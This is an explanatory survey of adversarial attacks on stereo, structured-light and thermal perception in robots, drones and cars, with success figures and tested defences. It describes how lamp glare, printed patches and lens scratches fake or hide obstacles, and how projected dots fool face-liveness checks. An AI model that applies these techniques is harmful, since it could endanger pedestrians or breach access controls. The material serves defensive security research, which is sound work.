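# Adversarial robustness of depth and thermal sensing in multimodal perception systems

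## How depth and thermal cameras work, and what counts as an attack on them

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine perception system keeps giving correct answers while someone is trying to cause errors. Most research on it concerns colour images, but robots, drones and autonomous vehicles often also carry depth cameras, which give a distance for each pixel, and thermal cameras, which image the heat that objects emit. Engineers add these sensors because colour cameras perform poorly at night, in fog and against glare, where sensors that rely on different physics often keep working. The stream of data from one kind of sensor is called a channel, and a multimodal system combines several channels.

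Depth and thermal cameras can compensate for a colour camera in the dark, but not necessarily under attack. Each sensor converts light or heat into numbers differently, and an attacker can interfere at any stage of the conversion.

### Four ways to measure distance, and one way to estimate it

A stereo camera is two cameras mounted side by side, a known distance apart. A nearby object appears at clearly different horizontal positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. This shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity. For each small patch of the left image, software searches the right image for the matching patch, measures the disparity and converts it to a distance, which is inversely proportional to the disparity. A wrong match therefore gives a wrong distance. Matching is difficult on a blank wall, which has no distinctive features, and on a picket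 fence, where many patches look alike. Some models add a projector that casts an infrared pattern onto the scene to give blank surfaces texture. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the RealSense D-series, a widely used family of depth cameras, as an example.

Structured light replaces one of the two stereo cameras with a projector. The projector casts a known infrared pattern, the camera records where each element lands, and the displacement gives the distance by triangulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, classes this with stereo, although the device emits light, because distance still comes from matching positions rather than timing. A stereo camera with a projector can usually match natural texture when its pattern fades, but a structured-light camera can match only the pattern. The textbook gives a good working range of 0.5 to 4 metres and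 notes that bright ambient light causes problems by washing out the pattern.

Time-of-flight cameras light the scene and work out how long the light takes to return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 centimetres of distance. Direct devices time the returning photons. Indirect devices emit light whose brightness oscillates and measure how far the returning oscillation lags behind. The lag repeats after a full cycle, so beyond a certain distance the readings start again from zero. In *VisionSIM*, a simulator built to reproduce the flaws of real sensors, Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 35-megahertz oscillation, for which the readings repeat at about 4.3 metres. A wall 5 metres away would then read as 0.7 metres. Manufacturers commonly combine several frequencies to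 distinguish between such distances.

Lidar uses the same physics. It sends laser light out in many directions, times each return, and builds a cloud of points. *Physical AI* contrasts this cloud, which is generally sparse and irregular, with the regular grid of a depth camera. Vehicles rely on lidar much as indoor robots rely on depth cameras. The boundary between lidar and depth cameras is loose, and Jungerman and colleagues classify indirect time-of-flight cameras as lidar.

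All four devices take measurements, but a model that estimates depth from a single colour image infers it from regularities in its training data, such as the usual size of cars, the way roads narrow with distance, and the tendency of things lower in the frame to be nearer. It has to rely on these because a small car close by and a large one far off can fill exactly the same pixels. If a life-size photograph of a corridor is pasted on a wall, such a model may well output the depth of a corridor, whereas a time-of-flight camera would measure the distance to the wall. An attack on one of these models is an attack on the colour channel, even though the model's output looks like a depth image, and it is no evidence that a depth camera would fail. Stereo is a mixed case because many current systems do their matching with a neural network, so a real measurement passes through a learned stage that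 has its own weaknesses.

### How a thermal camera makes a picture

Objects at everyday temperatures emit long-wave infrared radiation, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. A thermal camera detects this radiation, so it needs no lamp. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues explain in *The Heat is On*, their 2026 security study of thermal cameras for vehicles, that the lens is made of germanium or zinc selenide because ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths.

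An array of bolometers sits behind the lens, with one tiny suspended membrane per pixel. Radiation warms the membrane, which changes its electrical resistance, and a circuit reads the change. The membrane typically takes 5 to 15 milliseconds to warm and cool, according to Jungerman and colleagues, so moving hot objects leave a smear. The radiation reaching the membrane depends on an object's surface as well as its temperature. A surface emits radiation in proportion to its emissivity, a material property between 0 and 1, and reflects radiation from its surroundings in proportion to the rest. Polished metal has low emissivity and mostly reflects its surroundings, so it looks cold even when it is not. An attacker can therefore change how an object looks to a thermal camera by changing its surface, without heating or cooling it.

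The raw image is poor because every membrane responds a little differently and the responses drift as the camera warms up. *Development and Performance of an Instrumentation Laboratory for Infrared Medical Imaging* (2026) shows gradients and column stripes in the uncorrected image of a sheet of black-painted paper, which ought to look uniform. After correction, the pixels scattered by no more than 0.045 of a degree. In the field, thermal cameras have to repeat this non-uniformity correction every few minutes. Some close a shutter in front of the detector to get a uniform reference, which briefly interrupts the video. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) points to such gaps in one drone-tracking dataset, with less fixed-pattern noise after each. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that thermal cameras for cars commonly have no shutter and instead adjust the gain and offset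 of each pixel while the view stays open. In that design, the scene in front of the camera can affect the correction.

The last step is equalization, which compresses the corrected signal from 14 or 16 bits (16,384 or 65,536 levels) to the 8 bits (256 levels) of a viewable image. The simplest method maps the coldest pixel to black and the hottest to white and spaces everything else evenly between, so one hot exhaust pipe leaves few levels for the rest of the scene. Histogram equalization gives more levels to the values that many pixels share. Plateau equalization, common in automotive cameras, limits how many levels those values can get, so that a large expanse of road or sky doesn't take nearly all of them. With any of these methods, a pixel's final brightness depends on the rest of the scene, so a pedestrian at a constant temperature can fade from white to grey when something hotter enters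 the frame.

### Thermal is not near-infrared

"Infrared camera" can mean either a near-infrared camera or a thermal camera. Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red, and an ordinary silicon image sensor can record it. Objects at room temperature emit almost none, so a near-infrared camera records reflected light and needs the sun or a lamp. Night-vision security cameras work this way, as do most depth cameras, which project near-infrared light and record its reflection. Near-infrared light passes through a window pane, but a thermal camera records the pane itself instead of the scene behind it. A printed pattern may remain visible in near-infrared, but it usually disappears in a thermal image because the ink and paper have nearly the same temperature and emissivity.

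The Skydio X10 drone has a thermal camera that is separate from its navigation cameras. For flight in complete darkness, the drone can be fitted with an attachment that lights the surroundings for the navigation cameras with visible or infrared lamps, according to Skydio's buyer's guide (2024).

### Which machines carry these sensors

Depth cameras are standard equipment on mobile robots. iFixit's *Boston Dynamics Spot* lists five pairs of pattern-projecting stereo cameras on the four-legged robot, which uses them to avoid collisions in all directions within a range of 4 metres. RealSense recommends its newest depth camera, the D585 Pro, for manipulation and navigation in humanoid robots and for obstacle avoidance in warehouse vehicles. It also claims that the camera's two projectors let it handle the repetitive patterns that defeat plain stereo. In March 2026 RealSense announced a demonstration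 with the robot maker LimX Dynamics in which depth cameras guided a humanoid, and said that such perception helps robots handle stairs and moving obstacles. According to Intel Capital's *RealSense Completes Spin Out from Intel, Raises $50 Million*, 60% of the world's autonomous mobile and humanoid robots use the company's cameras, though this is RealSense's own figure and is not backed by an independent count.

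Thermal cameras are used more often for inspection than for steering. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Cam 2* (2026) describes an add-on for Spot with a thermal camera that measures temperatures, designed for inspecting remote or hazardous sites. Bhupathiraju and colleagues name Skydio among the drone makers that use thermal cameras for obstacle avoidance, but Skydio's documents do not support this for the X10. Its *X10 Data Sheet* lists a 640 by 512 pixel thermal camera separately from the six navigation cameras. Teledyne FLIR, which supplies the thermal camera, lists its uses in *Innovating the Most Sensitive Uncooled Thermal Camera Drone Payload with Skydio* as checking solar panels, machinery and power equipment. A false heat image on such a drone would mislead the inspector but probably not change the flight path.

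Among robotaxis, Zoox is the clearest case of thermal imaging in the driving system. FLIR has announced that it supplies Zoox's thermal cameras, and NVIDIA, which makes the vehicle's processors, lists long-wave infrared among the sensors. The Robot Report quotes a Zoox manager who counts it as one of three sensor types in each corner pod. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025), a brochure for riders, lists only cameras, radars and lidars, perhaps because it counts thermal cameras as cameras. Waymo (2026) describes cameras, lidar, radar and microphones on its sixth-generation vehicles, but no thermal camera.

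### Combining the channels

A pedestrian in dark clothes crossing an unlit road may appear as a faint smudge in a colour image and a bright upright shape in a thermal image. Fusion combines the two into one answer, and it can happen at three points.

In early fusion, software aligns the two images pixel by pixel and stacks them, so that each pixel has red, green, blue and heat values. A single network then uses these values to detect pedestrians. The network can learn fine relations between colour and heat, but the images must line up, which is difficult when the two cameras are in slightly different places.

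Middle fusion processes each image in its own network for the first stages. These networks produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record edges, limbs and other useful patterns, and the model merges the maps before it makes a prediction. Many designs learn how much weight to give each channel. At night the model should give more weight to the thermal features, but it has no built-in way to distinguish a strong thermal feature caused by a person from one caused by a heat lamp. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe early and middle fusion as the typical choices for colour and thermal cameras.

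Late fusion runs two complete detectors and combines their outputs. Suppose the colour detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.2, the thermal detector gives 0.9, and the system brakes when the average is above 0.5. The average is 0.55, so the car brakes. If an attack lowers the thermal score to 0.5, the average drops to 0.35 and the car drives on, even though both detectors still report a possible pedestrian. No rule for combining the scores prevents both missed pedestrians and false braking. Braking when either detector is confident would resist many attacks that hide people, but the car would also brake for any phantom that appears in one channel. Requiring both detectors to be confident would prevent braking for those phantoms, but an attack on one channel could then hide a pedestrian.

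### What an attacker does, and where

In the classic adversarial example, which is digital, the attacker edits the stored image. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred studies, defines it as an image x with a small change δ, below some limit ε, such that the model's answer F(x + δ) is no longer the true label y. In a physical attack, the attacker works with objects, light or heat in the scene, and the change has to survive being made and then captured by the sensor at different distances, at different angles and in different weather. In the survey's notation, δ becomes R(M(δ), c), where M is the making, R the re-capture and c the conditions. Both steps degrade the change, so the attacker usually stops trying to keep it invisible and uses an adversarial patch, a bounded surface with a bold pattern that people may notice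 but not find suspicious.

Digital attacks are harder to reproduce physically on thermal and depth sensors than on colour cameras. A good printer can reproduce almost any colour pattern, but heat spreads sideways and blurs edges, and creating a false distance requires a real shape or interference with the measurement. An attacker who edits a finished 8-bit thermal image also bypasses the lens, the correction and the equalization, any of which might have removed the pattern. A digital result on these channels therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but provides little evidence about whether anyone could exploit it from the roadside.

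*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, describes the usual limits on the attacker, who can change the surroundings or interfere with the sensor data but cannot touch the vehicle, its settings or its software. False data passes from perception, which estimates what is there, to planning, which decides what to do, and then to control, which moves the machine. A wrong detection is dangerous only if its effects reach control, but many studies examine only perception. The review covers 71 papers and six kinds of sensor, but not depth or thermal cameras.

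Within those limits an attack can enter at three places, which call for different remedies.

- **The scene.** A person behind an insulating screen gives off little heat towards the camera. The camera correctly records a cool surface, and even a perfect detector would have little to go on. Another kind of sensor might help.
- **The sensor and its processing.** Stray light can make a time-of-flight camera report a surface where there is none, and a heat source can upset a thermal camera's correction or equalization. The record is now false, and no retraining of the detector restores the missing measurement.
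- **The learned model.** The scene is as it appears and the record is sound, but a pattern in it pushes the network to a wrong conclusion. Better training may help here.

Real attacks often involve more than one of these. For example, a warm patch on a jacket changes the scene, its thermal signal passes through equalization, and the attack works only if the detector is vulnerable to that pattern.

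Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which change to each pixel lowers the score fastest. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has to test inputs on the target, or design the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. An attack described as black-box can still require some knowledge of the target. Bhupathiraju and colleagues call their attack black-box because it needs no access to the victim's hardware, firmware or models, but they assume that the attacker knows how the camera processes its images, from manuals or from tests on a similar unit. That assumption is reasonable for a mass-produced camera. When a system has a defence, the demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

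### Reading the scores

Research in this area often scores detectors by average precision (AP). A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the box around a real object enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. If the test images contain ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Lowering the confidence required to report a box finds more people but raises more false alarms. AP summarizes this trade-off over all confidence thresholds as one value from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean AP over object classes. A vehicle on the road uses a single threshold, so a fall in AP does not directly measure how many more pedestrians it would miss. Reported falls can also be ambiguous, since "a 50% drop"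 from 0.8 may mean a drop to 0.4 (half the value) or to 0.3 (50 percentage points).

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal, and the goal varies from paper to paper. In driving tests, Bhupathiraju and colleagues report pedestrian misdetection of up to 100% and false obstacles in up to 91% of cases. These figures measure different goals, each under the conditions most favourable to the attack. The rate also depends on whether a trial is one video frame or a whole approach, and whether the count excludes people the detector would have missed anyway. If a detector misses 30% of distant pedestrians on a normal night and those misses are counted, an attack with a 40% success rate may have added only 10 percentage points.

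### Attack and corruption

Sensors also fail without being attacked. Corruption is damage to the data that no one has optimised, such as that caused by noise, fog, dirt or a dead sensor. Several of the entries below come from Jungerman and colleagues and from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

| Sensor | Ordinary cause | What appears in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Blank or repetitive surface | Holes, or a confident wrong distance |
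| Structured light | Strong sunlight | Missing depth |
| Indirect time-of-flight camera | Object beyond the repeat distance; motion | Far things look near; torn edges |
| Single-photon lidar | Highly reflective road sign | Sign appears too close, with ghost points around it |
| Thermal camera | Recently touched desk, radiator just switched off | Warm shapes with no person or working heater behind them |

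Engineers routinely work on such faults. Waymo describes cleaning systems for rain, grime and ice on its cameras, and a lidar redesign to avoid distortion near reflective signs. An attack may use the same physics. A hot object at the roadside can wash out a pedestrian in the thermal image whether a road crew or an attacker left it there.

A corruption test measures a system's average performance over sampled conditions, while an attacker searches for a condition that makes the system fail and then creates it at a chosen place and time. Good results in fog and noise therefore don't guarantee any minimum level of performance against an attacker. Attacks also weaken the usual argument for adding sensors. If two channels each miss one pedestrian in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in ten thousand. Independence is a fair approximation when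 the cause is a dirty lens, but not when someone designs an object to fool both sensors.

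## Attacks on stereo depth cameras

A stereo camera calculates distance from disparity, so an attacker who can make the matching software pair the wrong parts of the two images can control the calculated distance, at least roughly.

### How a wrong match becomes a wrong distance

Take two identical cameras facing the same way, with a focal length of f pixels and a distance B, called the baseline, between their lenses. A point lies at depth z in front of them and a distance X to the right of the left camera's axis. By similar triangles, the point appears fX/z pixels from the centre of the left image and f(X − B)/z pixels from the centre of the right image. Subtracting one from the other eliminates X and leaves the disparity d:

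d = fB/z, and therefore z = fB/d

Since the focal length f and the baseline B are constant, the camera only has to find the disparity d in each frame. If f is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, fB is 84, and an object at 3 metres has a disparity of 28 pixels. If the software computes 27 pixels instead, the measured depth is 3.11 metres, which is a small error. At 21 metres the disparity is only 4 pixels, and the same one-pixel error gives a depth of 28 metres.

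Repeating patterns cause much larger errors. For each candidate disparity, the software computes a cost, which is low when the two image patches look alike, and it normally selects the candidate with the lowest cost. If the object at 3 metres carries a pattern that repeats every 12 pixels, disparities of 28, 16 and 4 pixels all match equally well, giving depths of 3, 5.25 and 21 metres. If the pattern is wide enough, a disparity of 40 pixels also matches, giving 2.1 metres. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of printed patterns, writes this ambiguity as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C is the cost at pixel x, d is the disparity, s is the repeat length and n is any whole number.

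The correct candidate can't be identified from the pattern alone, so practical matching software also uses the pattern's edges and surroundings, and assumes that neighbouring pixels usually lie at similar distances. This is often enough to find the right match on a tiled wall. An attacker has to either defeat these aids or put something into the two images that matches better than the real scene does.

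### Light shone into the lenses

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) say in *DoubleStar* that they were the first to attack the stereo cameras of drones and robots. They shone two bright lights at the camera from a distance, aimed so that the glare from one dominated the left image and the glare from the other dominated the right. The software matched the two glares as a single object, although they came from lamps placed well apart.

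The geometry determines how far away the false object appears. Suppose the lamps are at distance z and a distance s apart. If the left camera mainly records the right-hand lamp and the right camera mainly records the left-hand one, the gap between the lamps adds to the disparity, which becomes f(B + s)/z. The camera then reports a distance of zB/(B + s), which is always less than z. For a 12-centimetre baseline and lamps 1 metre apart and 4 metres away, the false obstacle appears at 0.43 metres. The attack is black-box because the attacker can calculate this distance without knowing the matching algorithm.

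If each lamp instead dominates the image on its own side, the gap between the lamps, s, is subtracted, and the disparity becomes f(B − s)/z. When the lamps are farther apart than the lenses, the disparity is negative and corresponds to no point in front of the camera. But real glare covers many pixels, and the software sometimes still matched parts of the two glares and reported a distant object.

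Lens flare can also cause a false match. Some light bounces between the surfaces inside a lens and leaves a faint green spot in the image, directly across the image centre from the lamp. This mirroring reverses the sign of the disparity. The arrangement that gives an impossible negative disparity for the glares can therefore give a large positive one for the flare spots, which creates a false obstacle nearby. At night, flare attacks worked on the drone even when both lamps were outside the camera's field of view.

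Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on two stereo cameras sold for robots, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and on a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. They report that it worked with the lights up to 15 metres from the camera at night and 8 metres by day. The false depths ranged from 0.5 to 16 metres, but the drone reacts to obstacles closer than 6 metres. With the lights 15 metres away, the only false depth on the drone was 16 metres, which is too far to affect its flight. The attack produced false obstacles within the 6-metre limit from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 metres by day.

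The study also examined how the error affected the drone's flight. With the lights 7 metres away, the drone stopped in mid-air even though the pilot was pushing the throttle forward. In a flight mode that steers around obstacles, it drifted off course, and small movements of the lights made it shake from side to side.

These flights were at only 1 metre per second and 2 to 3 metres above the ground. The daytime tests were at 4,000 lux, while direct sunlight is often ten times brighter, and the researchers say that stronger light, faster flight or greater height could make the attack fail. One likely reason bright light weakens the attack is that the camera automatically shortens its exposure, so the background stays clear and the injected light stands out less. The faint flare spots were affected most, and attacks based on them usually failed on the drone by day.

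A different matching algorithm would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Zhou and colleagues ran image pairs recorded during the ZED attack through three neural matching networks. All three produced the false obstacle from the glares, and two also produced it from the flare spots, which the third apparently smoothed away.

### Printed patterns that disappear

A printed board needs no power and nobody to aim it, but the attacker can't show each camera a different pattern, because both lenses record the same board from slightly different positions. Digital attacks don't have this restriction, and many earlier ones changed the left and right images separately.

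Xing and colleagues first tried repeating a texture across a patch, which had little effect. They inserted patches into images from KITTI, a widely used collection of stereo recordings from a car, and ran the neural matching network RAFT-Stereo on them. The network estimated the depth of a plain repeating patch at 7 metres to be 7.1 metres. Adding what they call horizontal gaps between the repeated pieces raised the estimate to 7.2 metres, vertical gaps raised it to 12.7 metres, and a grid of both raised it to 14.1 metres.

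They don't fully explain why gaps help. The direction of the search is probably part of the reason. The software looks for matches along a row of pixels, so evenly spaced vertical bands give it a series of strong edges that all look alike, whereas horizontal bands give it little to confuse along that row. That would explain why the vertical gaps did so much more than the horizontal ones, if the names describe the bands as they appear on the patch.

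The fixed grid was still weak at close range, where a hidden obstacle matters most. The full DepthVanish method therefore optimises the texture and the gaps together, aiming for zero disparity over the whole patch. Since z = fB/d, zero disparity means infinite distance, so a successful patch disappears from the foreground. One extra term in the optimisation pushes every pixel towards black or white, and another penalises fine variation between neighbouring pixels, which together produce bold shapes with crisp gaps. Removing the black-or-white term made the attack much weaker.

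On 40 KITTI image pairs, the patch made the networks DeepPruner and STTR read 97% and 92% of its pixels, respectively, as far too distant. An earlier whole-image attack, cut down to the same patch, reached only 8% and 5%, but the researchers concede that this comparison is unfair because the earlier method wasn't designed for patches. Their own fixed grid of gaps with an optimised texture is a better baseline. It reached 55% on DeepPruner but only 5% on STTR, so such a grid is evidently not enough to fool every network.

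Xing and colleagues also printed the patch, mounted it on a white board and photographed it with a phone, which they moved by hand between the left and right shots. The networks still generally placed the board too far away, but by less than in the digital tests. The researchers attribute the smaller errors to changes in lighting and the imprecise photography, which is plausible, since a slight tilt of the phone between shots can disturb the matching on its own.

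Patches optimised on five different networks all disrupted the depth image of a real depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435i, and the effect persisted when the board was rotated. However, the evidence consists of pictures of depth maps, with no error in metres and no success rate.

The researchers also don't say whether the camera's infrared projector was on. The projector casts a dense pattern of dots on the board, which could break up the repetition that the attack depends on. If it was on, the patch overcame a feature intended for difficult surfaces, but if it was off, the result applies mainly to places where the projected pattern is too faint to help, such as a sunny street.

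### Searching for patterns instead of pixels

Xing and colleagues' patches often worked on networks other than the one they were optimised for. But Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between networks more systematically in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* and found that patches made by ordinary pixel optimisation transfer badly.

A neural matching network extracts features from both images, scores the candidate disparities, smooths the scores across neighbouring pixels and converts them into a disparity map. Liu and colleagues optimised patches against each of these four steps in nine networks, requiring each patch to look the same to both lenses. Most patches worked on the network they were made for. The researchers then tested each network's patches on the other eight networks. Depending on the step attacked, the patches had almost no effect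 in 61 to 72 of the 72 pairings.

Their measure, D1-all, is the share of pixels on the patch whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. "Almost no effect" here means a score below 0.1. The score doesn't measure how large the errors are in metres. On the example camera, a surface at 3 metres counts as wrong if it reads as 3.4 metres, but a surface at 21 metres counts as wrong only if it reads as less than 12 metres or more than 84. A high score therefore means that most of the patch is misplaced, but the robot might still see an obstacle in roughly the right place.

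Their alternative, PatchHunter, describes a patch by nine properties instead of adjusting individual pixels. The properties include its shape, colour, texture and sharpness, whether it has holes, and whether it repeats, and they combine into about 44,000 possible patterns. A reinforcement learning program proposes a pattern, receives the resulting D1-all score as its reward, and gradually proposes more of the kinds that score well. The attack needs only the network's output, or a substitute network's if the attacker can't query the target.

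The best patterns scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on KITTI images that the search had not used. They also transferred much better, with none of the 72 pairings scoring below 0.1 and 60% scoring above 0.5.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, which they say all the patterns share, but only five of the nine winning patterns have all three, and the highest-scoring one has no holes. Still, in three of the patterns that had these features, removing any one of them noticeably lowered the score. The holes probably help because the network relies on surfaces being continuous, and a panel full of openings, much like a picket fence, breaks that continuity every few pixels.

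Repetition also explains part of the gap between the two methods. When Liu and colleagues optimised the pixels of one small block and tiled it across the patch, the share of failed pairings fell from 85–100% to 19–29%. The earlier patches therefore transferred poorly largely because they lacked repeating structure, though pixel optimisation also contributed.

For a physical test, the researchers drove a ground vehicle with a stereo camera towards two boards, each about a metre across, from 10 metres away to 2 metres. One board combined holes, repetition and sharp edges. The other carried an optimised pattern, which they had strengthened by tiling. These are the average D1-all scores that Liu and colleagues report:

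| Distance to the boards | Board with holes, repetition and sharp edges | Board with tiled, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 0.907 | 0.443 |
| 4–6 m | 0.672 | 0.072 |
| 6–8 m | 0.373 | 0.039 |
| 8–10 m | 0.223 | 0.082 |

The structured board did better at every distance, but its effect was weakest at the longest one, where the vehicle had the most time to respond. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so these distances are more relevant to a slow delivery robot than to a car in traffic. The structured board scored about 0.70 in normal daylight, but about 0.43 in shadow and about 0.41 in direct noon sun.

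The vehicle carried no lidar to measure the true distances, so the researchers painted over the boards in the recorded images with plain, unusual colours, ran the same network again and treated its output as the true distances. The scores show how much the pattern changed the network's output compared with a plain surface. This is a reasonable substitute if the network estimates the distance to the plain surface accurately, as it appears to in the published images, but it isn't an independent measurement. The researchers ran two research networks on camera images and did not test braking or steering.

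### A scratch on one lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that damages the camera instead of altering the scene. It assumes a more powerful attacker than most studies do, because someone has to reach the lens or its protective cover, for example while the vehicle is parked. The attacker does not have to stay nearby afterward.

A scratch on the front of a lens is too close to be in focus, so it is nearly invisible in an ordinary picture. But when a compact bright light such as a headlight shines through it, the scratch scatters some of the light into a long streak. The scratch determines the line along which the streak can lie, and the light's position determines where on that line it appears. If the light belongs to an approaching car, the streak follows the car across the image.

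Most of the study concerns networks that estimate depth from a single colour image, not depth cameras. In simulated tests on driving recordings from the nuScenes dataset, scratches optimised for a particular network made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away on average. Random scratches had smaller effects. In a physical test by day, a car about 20 metres away appeared to be about 26 metres away. With the car's lights off at night, the same scratched cover changed the average reading by less than 2%, which is good evidence that the streak caused the error.

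He and colleagues also recorded a scene with an Intel RealSense stereo camera behind clean covers, then recorded it again with a scratched glass cover over one of the two lenses. In the area of the streak, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away. On the example camera from the start of this section, disparity would jump from 4 pixels to 42.

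The software may miss the problem even though the streak has no counterpart in the clean lens's image. It compares candidate matches with each other and can select a poor one if the correct one has become worse. Many stereo programs also match in the opposite direction and discard pixels where the two results disagree. He and colleagues don't report their camera's exact model, the state of its projector, or whether it used such a check.

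The stereo experiment showed, in a single demonstration, that damage to one lens can create a convincing false obstacle. It did not establish whether an attacker could choose the obstacle's distance. It also had no random scratch for comparison, so an accidental scratch might have the same effect. Operators therefore have reason to inspect the lenses for both deliberate and accidental damage.

### Countermeasures

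Zhou and colleagues tested the most direct remedies against injected light by running the RealSense D415 with its infrared projector off and then on, indoors and outdoors, in various lighting and at various distances. The false obstacle appeared every time. They describe this as a test of sensor fusion, but it is a weak test because the projected pattern reaches the software through the same lenses as the glare. They suspect that the bright light washed out the pattern. The result doesn't settle the open question about the D435i and printed patches, because a printed board reflects the projected dots and does not overwhelm them with light.

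In experiments, polarizing filters removed glare from the sun and other strong lights, but not the glares or flare spots of the attack. The paper discusses two other defenses without testing them. A lens hood would block some light from outside the field of view, but it would also narrow the camera's view and would not block light from a lamp in front of it. Software could look for overexposed pixels, which both kinds of false match produce. This seems promising as an alarm, but the sun and ordinary headlights also overexpose pixels, and an attacker could still stop a drone that halts at every alarm by setting the alarm off.

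Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of retraining as defences against patterns. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacks generated during training, failed when those attacks were pixel-optimised patches. Two of the three networks became useless even on normal images. The third, Mocha, stayed accurate on normal images but remained vulnerable to the structured patterns. Generating the training attacks with PatchHunter would have been too slow, because each search takes hundreds of steps.

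They had more success with a cheaper method. They retrained the networks on images containing patches with holes, repetition and sharp edges, and chose the other properties at random. They then tested the patterns they already had, and also ran a new search against each retrained network. The new search is an adaptive attack, at least within the same set of patterns. The D1-all scores were:

| Network | Best pattern before retraining | Earlier patterns after retraining | New search after retraining |
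|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.842 | 0.019 | 0.337 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 0.858 | 0.009 | 0.308 |
| Mocha | 0.896 | 0.052 | 0.285 |

The earlier patterns almost stopped working, while the new ones kept roughly a third of the original effect. On PSMNet, for example, the new search found a chessboard texture with widely spaced holes, which the retraining had not covered. This is the most encouraging defence result in the four studies, because a patch that misplaces a third of its pixels is much less likely to hide an obstacle than one that misplaces nearly all of them. But the researchers tested it only on KITTI images, and they expect an attacker with a larger set of patterns to find more gaps.

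Xing and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggest training on similar patches and flagging sudden or physically implausible changes in the depth map. Flagging such changes might catch a board that vanishes from the map as the robot approaches, but a patch that is already misread when it enters the view would cause no sudden change.

He and colleagues evaluated countermeasures to the scratch only on a network that estimates depth from one image, so their figures may not carry over to stereo. At night, the attack made vehicles appear 23.0% farther away on average. Two programs that remove flare from images reduced this to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better by day, leaving 30% to 45% of the shift. One of the programs also erased real headlights, and both increased processing time from about 15 milliseconds per frame to 50 or 170, depending on the program. General image enhancement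 didn't solve the problem either, and a contrast filter made one version of the attack stronger. Training on scratched images helped little once the researchers optimised new scratches against the retrained network. They conclude that a defence probably has to check the lens.

All four groups also suggest comparing stereo with another kind of sensor, usually lidar, but none of them tested it.

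## Attacks on depth sensors that emit their own light

Structured-light cameras, time-of-flight cameras and lidars emit near-infrared light and calculate distance from what returns. They do not have to find the same point in two photographs, so they avoid most of the false matches that stereo cameras suffer. However, they have to distinguish their own returning light from light emitted by other sources, and their detectors measure only how much light arrives, where and when, which does not identify its source. An attacker who sends similar light to the right place at the right moment can therefore supply a false measurement, which the sensor converts into a distance as it would a real echo.

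The obvious defense is to make the emitted light unpredictable and reject any returning light that doesn't match it. Lidar makers have developed this defense further than makers of other depth sensors, and most of the attack research is also on lidar.

### A flat photograph with the depth of a face

In *DepthFake* (2023), Wu, Cheng and colleagues made a printed photograph pass for a solid head. They attacked face-recognition systems of the kind that unlock devices, approve payments and open doors. A photograph can fool a colour camera, so these systems add a liveness check, which looks for signs of a real person in the colour image and for the shape of a face in the depth image. The final comparison with the stored face generally uses only the colour image. A photograph of the right person passes it easily, so the liveness check is the main obstacle.

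The depth image comes from a structured-light camera, which projects tens of thousands of infrared dots in a fixed arrangement. At the factory, the camera records where each dot lands on a flat surface at a known distance z₀. On a surface at another distance z, the dot appears shifted by

Δ = fB(1/z − 1/z₀)

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the projector and the camera. This is the stereo formula with a stored picture in place of the second camera. If fB is 84, as in the stereo example, and the tip of a nose is half a metre away, the dots on a cheek 5 centimetres farther back land about 15 pixels from where they would on a flat surface at the nose's distance.

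Wu and colleagues projected a copy of the dot pattern onto the flat photograph, with each dot shifted as far as a real face would have shifted it. The camera measured these shifts correctly and reported a face. To find the face's shape from a single ordinary picture, the researchers trained a neural network that estimated depth with an average error below 2%. They also added small white squares to the printed photograph to raise its score on the colour check.

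The attacker needs physical access to the target and a camera of the same model to learn its dot pattern. The attack on the depth check needs no feedback from the target, but the attack on the colour check uses the confidence scores that the liveness program returns.

The tests used a commercial depth camera, the Orbbec Astra Pro, with three commercial liveness programs. They covered 50 faces, 40 from research datasets and 10 from volunteers. The researchers recorded 1,000 video frames for each face and counted a frame as a success if the program accepted it as a live person.

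| Liveness program | Success against the depth check | Success against the colour and depth checks together |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |

The average for the depth check is 79.4%. When the researchers fed their estimated depth images directly into the programs, nearly all passed, so most of the failures probably come from the projection. For the two checks together, the paper reports 59.4% in its summary and 57.4% in its results section, and the table supports the lower figure.

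Wu and colleagues also attacked a complete access-control device from Baidu, of a type used at Chinese airports and banks. Its liveness check accepted an average of 61% of frames, including runs of more than six in a row, which matters for products that require several accepted frames. The researchers covered the device's own dot projector for this test, presumably because two overlapping patterns would have disrupted the measurement.

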